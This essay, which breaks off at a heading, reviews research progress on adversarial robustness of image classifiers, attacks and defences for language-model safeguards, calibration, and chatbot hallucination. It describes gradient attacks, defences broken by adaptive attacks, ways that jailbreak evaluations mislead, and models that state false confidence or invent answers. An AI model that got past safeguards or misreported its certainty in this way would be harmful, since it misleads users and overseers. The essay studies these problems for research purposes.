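Field averages are more useful for estimating how much extra researchers speed up work on a problem that is already progressing steadily. If λ is between 0.4 and 0.5, as the Stockfish data and the 2016 survey suggest, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 30 to 40 percent. Work that would have taken ten years then takes seven or eight, whereas it would take five if no one duplicated anyone else's work. This is a rough guide at best, since one figure comes from chess tests and the other from the guesses of 71 people.

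## Adversarial robustness: thousands of papers and a partial solution

An image classifier that makes few mistakes on ordinary photographs can get nearly all of them wrong after someone alters them to fool it, even if the changes are too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have studied these altered images, called *adversarial examples*, in neural networks since 2013 and have written about 16,500 papers on them and related attacks. On the most popular benchmark, the best model still gets about a quarter of the images wrong.

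### The attack and the main defence

The benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Researchers train models on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, three per pixel (for red, green and blue). Under the standard rules, an attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, about 3 percent of the range. Papers write this limit as 8/255.

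The attacker usually has full access to the model and can calculate which changes will do the most harm. A model's *loss* measures how bad its answer is, and is high when the model gives the correct category a low probability. The attacker uses the *gradient* of the loss to find out whether raising each of the 3,072 numbers would make the answer worse or better. In the PGD attack (projected gradient descent), software moves every number a small step in the harmful direction, returns any number that has moved by more than 8 to that limit, and repeats. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, includes an ordinary classifier for comparison. It gets 94.78 percent of the original test images right, but none of the images altered by attacks of this kind.

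The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which researchers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers for the attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ], with no entry of δ larger than 8/255

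Here *x* is a photograph, *y* is its correct category, δ is the attacker's set of changes, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the model *f*. The inner part finds the changes that raise the loss *L* the most. The outer part adjusts the model to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. Nobody can find the exact worst case for every image, so researchers usually approximate it with ten steps of PGD, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as normal.

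### How researchers score a defence

Robust accuracy is also impossible to measure exactly. Even if the attacker uses only whole numbers, each of the 3,072 values has 17 options, so the number of permitted versions of a photograph has about 3,780 digits. Researchers run several attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

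Research teams used to choose which attacks to test their own defences against, and a weak attack made a defence look strong. AutoAttack, released in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. RobustBench reports AutoAttack scores for published models, along with a lower score if someone has found a stronger attack. The stronger attack is often *adaptive*, meaning it was designed to get around a particular defence.

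Adaptive attacks change which model is at the top of the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28 percent as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is the AutoAttack score of an existing robust model after researchers added an operation called MeanSparse. An adaptive attack lowered it to 73.10 percent, slightly below the original model's 73.71 percent. RobustBench also lists a second CIFAR-10 model with MeanSparse, and a third on its leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a harder test with 100 categories. Both of these models gained one or two points under AutoAttack, but under adaptive attacks they did worse than they had without MeanSparse. The record is therefore still the 73.71 percent that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024.

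One newer paper, Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), reports 76.4 percent after changing how one of Bartoldson's models makes its final decision. The original model scored 74.1 percent under the same specially designed attack procedure. Wang acknowledges that the new method makes gradients less useful to an attacker. To compensate, the procedure attacks two substitute versions of the model and adds an attack that needs no gradients. This is a serious attempt at a fair test, but many earlier defences that interfered with gradients failed as soon as other people attacked them.

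### Papers and percentage points

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking defences, kept a list of arXiv papers on adversarial examples. A reading guide by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, put the total at "1000+". The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Waseda University then announced on its *New pages* that it would continue the list, using software to pick out new papers similar to those already on it. By September 1, 2026, it had found 2,806 more.

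The table compares these counts with the best robust accuracy on RobustBench at the end of each year, after any adaptive attacks. There are no paper counts for the years in between.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Gain in points | Papers listed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | – | – |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 15.5 | over 1,000 (November) |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 6.3 | – |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 0.7 | – |
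| 2022 | 66.6% | 0 | – |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 4.5 | – |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 2.6 | – |
| 2025 | 73.7% | 0 | 13,697 (September) |
| 2026 | 73.7% | 0 | about 16,500 (September) |

From the end of 2019 to September 2025, the list grew by up to 12,700 papers and the record rose by 14.2 points, or roughly 900 papers per point. Over the next year, the list grew by 2,806 papers and the record did not rise. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement since 2018 had come by the end of 2020, when the field was much smaller.

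Papers per point is a crude measure, mainly because most of the papers were not about raising this score. The list covers attacks as well as defences, and the entries for August 2026 include work on malware detectors, speech software, robots, trading systems and language models. Some of the methods on RobustBench are meant to speed up training or shrink models. Percentage points also don't all represent equal progress, since the first few may have been the easiest to gain. Bunzel found nothing on the leaderboard from after 2024, so the score may be flat in the final years because people stopped submitting models.

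Even so, the record did not rise faster as the literature grew, which it would have done if progress were proportional to the number of papers.

### Defences that only looked robust

Many published defences failed when other researchers examined them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined the defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) reports that the vast majority did not make models more robust. They made the loss so hard to optimise that standard attacks failed, but slightly modified attacks still worked.

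For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value in an image before passing it to the model. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Images that fool the model still exist, however, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect, and gave detailed advice on testing them. Carlini and three colleagues then spent two months attacking thirteen newer defences and broke all of them in basically the same way as before, though Carlini had expected to find improvement. Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, which he considered a big improvement, but the attacks were too weak. The papers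 also contained long arguments that their defences did not have the familiar flaw.

Carlini's team chose defences that looked interesting, so the thirteen are not a random sample, but RobustBench has similar cases. Two models from papers at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 have a robust accuracy below 0.3 percent. A model from 2021 scored 71.28 percent under AutoAttack, which would have been a record by almost five points. When the test added images designed to fool the older model it was based on, its score fell to 64.20 percent, below the older model's 66.56 percent.

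Carlini suggested several reasons for these failures. Testing a defence properly is difficult, especially for people who have not worked in security. The leading conferences were each receiving between 50 and 100 new defences, and too few reviewers knew how to check them, so some broken ones were accepted by luck. Researchers also had little reason to attack their own defences as hard as they could, because breaking one after six months of work would leave them with nothing to publish.

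Growth in a field can worsen its shortage of reviewers. If the field attracts new authors faster than it trains people to check their work, a larger share of its effort goes into defences that don't work, and Cotton-Barratt's model overstates the value of extra researchers. The evidence also fits Habryka's view that a small group can achieve more than a large one, since in two months four people overturned the results of thirteen teams. But breaking a defence is easier than building one, and nobody in the small group had a working alternative to adversarial training.

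### What raised the record

The methods that held up were mostly forms of adversarial training with more images and computing power. RobustBench lists results from the 2020 paper *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. A large network scored 57.14 percent when trained on only the standard photographs, and 65.87 percent when trained on additional ones as well. A much smaller network scored 62.76 percent with the additional photographs. The extra data therefore added almost nine points, and the larger network added about three.

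Theorists had expected robust models to need more data, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018).

Researchers then turned to synthetic images. The model that held the record at the end of 2023 used 50 million of them, and the one that held it at the end of 2024 used 300 million. These images came from generators developed to make realistic pictures, so part of the improvement came from general progress in AI. But general progress alone was not enough, because ordinary classifiers have no resistance to these attacks, and Ren and colleagues found that greater capability did not help even among image models trained to resist them.

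Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how far this approach could go. They trained models with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and varied the quality of the images as well. They then fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the dataset. For perfect synthetic images it is

*L* = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β + *E*

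where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of images, and the other symbols on the right are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger model reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, and it is higher when the images are less realistic.

The formula implied that models and datasets should grow at about the same rate, and that earlier teams had used models too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this using as much computation as an earlier leading method. A model less than a third as large, trained on more images, scored 71.59 percent, compared with 70.69 for the earlier method. They then set the current record using more computation.

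But they also concluded that scaling alone would not get much further. Even with unlimited perfect images, they estimated that reaching human performance, at around 90 percent, would take about 10^30 calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips then available. Their record model needed a little over a billionth of that. Closing the gap would take nearly 30 doublings of computing power to gain about 16 percentage points, or roughly half a point per doubling. An extrapolation this long could be badly wrong. A better training method would also change it, which is why they recommended working on methods instead of just scaling up.

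### Why the ceiling is near 90 percent

The scaling law levels off at around 90 percent, so something other than a shortage of data or computing power must explain the last 10 points. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under attack. Assuming people would correctly label every image the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46 percent, almost the same as the predicted ceiling.

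The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the attacks had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some of these no longer showed any clear object. In 39 percent of the invalid images, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, because the altered picture looked like something else.

With the invalid images removed, the model scores 79.49 percent and people score 96.46 percent. So the benchmark makes models look worse than they are, and no model should be expected to reach 100 percent on it, but the model still trails people by 17 points. The human figures are rough because the study tested only three people, all of whom helped write it, and because the attacks were aimed at the model. People might have done worse on images designed to fool them.

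Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the remaining gap. They adjusted random noise until a classifier was more than 90 percent confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times to estimate how many independent ways an image could vary and still be classified as a cat. The estimate was about 10 for real photographs of one category and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images an ordinary classifier accepted. The images that the classifier accepts as cats therefore fill almost the whole space of possible images, so a photograph of a dog is never far from one of them.

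Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images. Even in the most robust networks, that range had about 250 dimensions, and most of the accepted images still looked like noise to people. This correlation does not prove that narrowing the range would make a model robust, but the results suggest that even networks with the best defences still classify images very differently from people.

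### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary models do. Bunzel measured this for 186 models on RobustBench. The 98 models defended against changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 averaged 87.5 percent accuracy on unaltered images, 12 points below the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

The best robust models do better than this average. The MeanSparse model gets 93.6 percent of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model. It still makes about 13 times as many errors, a large sacrifice for a company that may never be attacked. The accuracy gap is wider on CIFAR-100, at 75.1 percent compared with 96.1 percent. Not all of the gap comes from robustness, because the best ordinary models also use different designs and sometimes more data. Bunzel's comparison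 with similar networks is meant to correct for this, but about half of the robust models had no published score for an ordinary version of the same network.

Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, which concluded that the trade-off is inherent and not just a result of poor training. To see how this could happen, suppose that the shape of an animal's ears identifies it 90 percent of the time, and that an attacker cannot change the shape without breaking the rules. Thousands of faint details in the fur would raise accuracy to 99 percent, but a change of 8/255 is enough to reverse all of them. A model that relies on the details is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary images and almost never under attack, while a model that ignores them is right 90 percent of the time in both cases.

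The size of the unavoidable part is unclear. People recognise both ordinary and altered images well, and the average accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models on ordinary images rose from 87.1 percent for those published in 2018 to 91.4 percent for those published in 2024.

Guaranteeing robustness lowers accuracy even further. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images for which software can prove that no permitted change would make the model wrong. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the main measure in this line of work. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one model, from 2020, that its developers designed for such proofs. Its certified accuracy is 32.24 percent, and it gets only 44.73 percent of unaltered images right. The proofs also cover only changes within the 8/255 limit, and someone putting stickers on a stop sign can exceed that limit.

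### Language models

Many researchers have now moved from image classifiers to language models without solving the original problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, warn that another decade of work may achieve little, because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini, one of the paper's four authors, also took part in both re-evaluations of image defences, so these judgements are not independent.

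On CIFAR-10, an attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong category and no pixel value has changed by more than 8. For a chatbot, success might mean getting a harmful answer, but there is no formal definition of harm. The attacker can also write anything, and some studies allow the attacker to retrain the model.

Rando and colleagues discuss *unlearning*, which originally meant removing the influence of a particular training example. Researchers found exact solutions to that problem. With language models, they now want to remove everything a model knows about a subject such as biological weapons without damaging its knowledge of biology. It is hard to define exactly which knowledge to remove, or to check that the model no longer has it.

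The problems are harder to solve partly because text is made of separate words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a word slightly, so gradients are much less useful. Human experts still find stronger attacks than software does. This also makes defense harder, because adversarial training needs a steady supply of strong attacks. Without one, developers mostly train models to resist known attacks.

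To evaluate a defence, researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. These judges make mistakes, and some count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both models miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

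Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from a toy version to the real one. They also consider the objection that a chatbot's task may be simpler in one respect. A classifier must answer "cat" for cats and not for dogs, whereas a chatbot could refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the context. They reply that people can divide a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

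It may also be enough to make failures rare by surrounding a model with several layers of protection. The researchers accept that this has helped to protect users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test such complicated and secret systems. Finally, newer models do seem harder to attack than older ones. The researchers think this may be true of typical attacks, but that models have barely improved against the strongest ones.

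*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experts and software can still consistently get past the safeguards on leading models, but that doing so now takes much more effort because of developers' work. By that account, "not making any progress" is too strong. Making attacks require more effort brings the problem closer to being solved in practice, because many attackers will give up, though it doesn't guarantee protection against those who persist.

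Scaling may also help more with text than it did with CIFAR-10. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computing it took to defend spam filters, built from small language models of different sizes, so that a strong automated attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. The computing required for the defence rose more slowly than the computing used for the model's original training, falling from about 0.3 percent of it for the smallest model to about 0.03 percent for the largest. Two other text classification tasks showed the same trend. However, when the researchers used a weaker attack during training, no model reached the target. Spam filtering also has a clear right answer for each message, unlike the work of a general chatbot.

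## Calibration: a simple fix for one version of the problem

The standard fix for a badly calibrated image classifier adjusts a single number and takes a fraction of a second to fit. Four researchers at Cornell University introduced it in 2017, when few people were studying the calibration of large neural networks. It works well on data that resembles the training data but much less well on unfamiliar data, and it does not directly change the confidence that chatbots express in words. By comparison, thousands of papers on adversarial robustness have produced a partial defence that requires a lot of computation.

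### Expected calibration error

Written as a formula, perfect calibration means that

P(answer is right, given confidence *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Nobody can check this exactly, because a model might give a confidence of 0.8137 only once. Researchers instead sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

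ECE = sum over groups *g* of (*n*_g / *n*) × | accuracy_g − confidence_g |

Here *n*_g is the number of answers in group *g* and *n* is the total. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary model that gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 |
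| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points | 6.0 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points | 2.0 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 10.5 percentage points, and the model is overconfident in every group.

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. The imaginary model got 71 of its 100 answers right, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 71 percent, its ECE would be zero. With its original confidence scores, someone with time to check 20 answers could check the 20 least confident ones and catch 12 of the 29 mistakes. With the same confidence on every answer, they would have to pick 20 at random and would catch about 6.

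Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) noted in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that this trick works on any dataset. The Brier score guards against the trick because it also rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones. The original model scores 0.18 and the constant one 0.21, where lower is better. Since the Brier score also improves with accuracy, neither measure is enough by itself to define success.

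### Temperature scaling

A 2005 study found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) were surprised to find that newer, more accurate networks were not well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85 percent. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53 percent, and its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

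They suspected that the cause was how large networks train. Once a large network gets nearly all its training images right, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident in those answers. In one training run, the network's probabilities for test images got worse while its share of wrong answers fell from 29 to 27 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had good reason to keep training.

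A classifier first calculates a raw score for each category and then turns the scores into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before this last step:

probability of category *k* = exp(*z*_k / *T*) / sum over all categories *j* of exp(*z*_j / *T*)

where *z*_k is the raw score for category *k*. Suppose that a photograph gets scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. With *T* = 1, which changes nothing, the model is 84 percent confident that it shows a cat. With *T* = 2, its confidence falls to 63 percent. The order of the categories stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

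A developer chooses *T* by finding the value that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples that the model did not train on. Guo and colleagues measured ECE on separate test data.

| Test | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
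| Birds (photographs) | ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| 20 News (articles) | DAN 3 | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (articles) | DAN 3 | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The method removed most of the error on these photographs and about half on one set of news articles. It did not help on the Reuters articles, where the error was already below 1 percent. More complicated corrections were often worse. One that fitted a grid of numbers raised the error on CIFAR-100 to 25.49 percent, because it had too many numbers to fit from too few examples. When Guo and colleagues let each category have its own temperature, the fitted values were nearly equal, so a single number was enough.

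### Most of the research came after the fix

Reference lists give a rough idea of how much research there was. Guo and colleagues cited about 16 works on calibration or model uncertainty, the oldest from 1983. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) cited about 16 more, published in the four years after Guo's paper. Both lists leave out many papers, and other fields, such as weather forecasting, had studied calibration for decades. A reasonable guess is that researchers had written dozens of papers on calibrating neural networks before the fix and have written at least several hundred since.

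The method that works came before most of the papers on calibration, as we would expect if progress attracts researchers. Someone who looked only at the field today might assume that the large literature had produced the method.

The later papers offer many alternatives to temperature scaling. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), a theoretical study of the method, cites versions that choose a different temperature for each input. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) cites new loss functions and other changes to training. Yet *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a classifier after training. The later work may still have been useful, since some of it dealt with harder versions of the problem.

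In Cotton-Barratt's model, this problem had a low threshold, which took little effort to reach. Nobody could have known that in advance from the number of researchers. The four researchers also built on earlier work. Temperature scaling simplifies a method that John Platt published in 1999, and ECE dates from 2015.

### Unfamiliar data

Temperature scaling depends on future data resembling the examples used to choose *T*. If a camera lens gets dirty, a classifier will make more mistakes, but with the same *T* its confidence may stay almost as high as before.

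Ovadia and colleagues tested this by altering the images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. They also used records of clicks on online adverts and replaced some of the information about each advert with random values. They compared an uncorrected network with one corrected by temperature scaling and with an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

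| Altered data | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Advert clicks, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Advert clicks, upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

Temperature scaling still helped with the altered images, but for a quarter of the CIFAR-10 alterations the error was 18 percent or more. It made calibration worse on the advert data. Ensembles did best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten, but running five takes about five times as much computation as running one.

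None of these methods worked well on inputs from outside the categories the model was trained on. In one experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them with DNA from 60 other kinds mixed in. Even with the best method, answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were right less than 65 percent of the time.

### Newer image models

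Some of the later improvement in calibration came from work that concentrated on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the newest designs, including the Vision Transformer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. These designs were still better calibrated after the researchers applied temperature scaling to every model, and their calibration got worse more slowly as images became more distorted.

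This partly supports the view that general progress solves particular problems. But scale alone did not explain the improvement. Within most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones. Increasing the number of images in the first stage of training from 1.3 million to 300 million left one model's ECE almost unchanged, at about 1.8 percent after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the design of the network mattered more. Ren and colleagues later found that RMS calibration error had little correlation with capability, which also suggests that scale is not enough.

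Comparisons like these depend on how researchers group the answers. A group that covers a wide range of confidence can hide errors, because overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out. In a small group, chance alone can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 70 percent confidence, the share that are right will differ from 70 percent by about 11 points on average. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 1 point.

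Minderer and colleagues found that this chance error is usually larger for less accurate models. In one model family, the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of groups. A small difference in ECE between two papers may therefore not reflect a real difference in calibration, although the large reductions from temperature scaling are much harder to explain this way.

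### Language models before and after post-training

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of confidence in language models: the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80 percent sure"), and the confidence its wording suggests. A model can be well calibrated in one of these ways and badly calibrated in another. Temperature scaling changes the probabilities, but most users see only the text.

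A chatbot's training starts with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text. The result is called a *base model*, and *post-training* turns it into a chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found the same thing in several smaller models, which it tested on 22,267 factual questions. Post-training raised the ECE of Mistral-Nemo-12B from 1.7 to 26.4 percent and that of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 1.8 to 26.2 percent. The base models made many mistakes but seldom gave a wrong answer a high probability. After post-training, the models often gave invented answers a probability of 95 percent or more.

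Pretraining penalizes a model for giving wrong probabilities. If half of the texts in the training data continue a sentence one way and half another way, a base model does best by giving each continuation a probability of 50 percent. Training on people's preferences has no such penalty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Fine-tuning on example answers harmed calibration less than training on preferences did. However, base models became miscalibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step before answering.

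Part of the damage may come from the *reward model*, the software that scores answers during post-training. According to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), reward models often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. But training on problems with checkable answers, which does not depend on anyone's preferences, can also make models overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that ECE on mathematics problems was above 30 percent before such training and that overconfidence increased after it.

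The methods that made language models more useful also brought back poor calibration, which researchers had largely fixed in image classifiers. General progress can create problems as well as remove them, and the earlier research did not prevent this one.

Dedicated work can correct much of this miscalibration, at least on familiar questions. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3 models that had been through reinforcement learning and fine-tuned them on correct answers, some of which the models had written themselves. Their average ECE was 3.4 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for models given further reinforcement learning instead. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence. The model then stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

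Unfamiliar questions remain a problem. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten language models to predict how accurate their answers to factual questions would be. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' true accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked how consistently a model gave the same answer, so a model that always makes the same mistake will predict that it is right. Temperature scaling, a far simpler method, has much the same weakness.

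### The stated confidence of leading models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. Models must answer each question and state how confident they are. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam reports RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. This measure gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

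When the test came out, models typically scored under 10 percent, with calibration errors above 80 points. By December 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard scored 54.8 percent, with a calibration error of 39 points.

Much of this improvement could have happened without models becoming any better at recognising their mistakes. A model that was always 90 percent confident would have a calibration error of 80 points if it got 10 percent of the questions right, and 35 points if it got 55 percent right. The test also exaggerates overconfidence, because specialists' questions were included only if several leading models of the time answered them wrongly. Its questions are deliberately unfamiliar and difficult, unlike those in the ordinary test sets on which temperature scaling did well.

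However, models with similar accuracy have very different calibration errors. The second most accurate entry scored 46.5 percent with an error of only 20 points, so its average confidence was at most about 67 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy, 46.4 percent, but an error of 51 points. Two models with accuracy between 20 and 22 percent had errors of 34 and 72 points. If general capability determined calibration, the errors within each pair should have been much closer.

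Some of the measured error comes from mistakes in the test. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, which lowered Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error from 56 to 49 points. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74 to 45. The original test had counted some of the model's confident, correct answers as wrong, but the model was still badly overconfident after the corrections.

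*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the best models. It tested 15 models and one person on a set of questions, some with unknowable answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the person's 0.105. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did not have the best Brier score. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25 percent confidence. The best models were slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. One person is a weak standard of comparison, but the results show that some leading models can express doubt sensibly in the right conditions.

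Models are less well calibrated when they work as agents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six developers and found that they routinely reported 90 to 100 percent confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence in that range for nearly all its answers. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range.

Developers also rarely publish figures that would show whether calibration is improving. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at technical reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports covered dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration score. The two researchers called for every benchmark to include one, since many already record whether each answer is right and need only add the model's confidence.

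Some researchers think even this would be too narrow. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats many other faults as forms of miscalibration. For example, GPT-4o may choose 7 more than 60 percent of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. An agent that acts when it should have checked its work or asked for help is also miscalibrated in this broader sense, and ECE would not detect this fault. This definition makes the problem much larger than the one Guo and colleagues addressed.

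### The version that is solved

Calibration is close to solved on the benchmark for image classifiers that choose from a fixed list of categories and are tested on the same kind of images they were trained on. It can also be solved in practice where conditions stay the same, as they might for a camera above a factory line, if someone fits the temperature and checks it from time to time. The fit can still fail as soon as the images change. Calibration is not yet solved, even on the benchmark, for the confidence that language models state in words.

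## Hallucination: fast gains and an argument about their cause

Chatbots often answer a question even when they can detect that they are probably wrong, instead of saying so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

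This is *false recall*, in which the model has no document to consult and relies on what it absorbed in training. A model can also contradict material that the user has supplied, for example by adding a clause to its summary of a contract that isn't in the original. More knowledge of the world helps reduce false recall but does little to prevent this second kind of error. Invented citations are usually false recall, but they are worth treating separately because anyone can check whether a cited source exists, so there are counts of them from courts and journals.

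### How much research there is

*I-CALM* (2026), a study of how to make models decline questions they can't answer, calls hallucination and abstention "well-developed subliteratures". Kalai and colleagues cite two general surveys of ways to reduce hallucination, from 2023 and 2024, and a 2025 paper that lists nine proposed causes. No standard count of papers exists, but a cautious guess is several hundred a year, and the true number could be much higher.

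Work inside AI companies is harder to see. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the Kalai paper for general readers, says that the company is working hard on the problem but not how many people are involved. A developer can make a model say "I don't know" more often by changing what it rewards in post-training, without publishing anything about it. A count of authors could therefore miss the most important work on hallucination.

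### Forecasts that the problem would soon disappear

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", as Nieman Lab reported. He was wrong, whether he meant the beginning or the end of that year. In September 2025 OpenAI still described hallucination as a fundamental challenge for all large language models. Two months later, 33 of the 36 models in a new test of difficult factual questions gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

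Others doubted that the problem would ever go away. In August 2023, the linguist Emily Bender told the Associated Press, "This isn't fixable" (O'Brien, 2023). She gave no date or measure, so her forecast is hard to score, but the progress since then counts against a strong reading of it.

Her remark inspired a question on a play-money prediction market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, where traders at one point put the chance at 8 percent. The problem still existed at the end of 2025, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.006, compared with 0.81 for a 90 percent forecast. The traders deserve less credit if they settled on 8 percent late in the period, when the answer was becoming obvious.

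### How AA-Omniscience works

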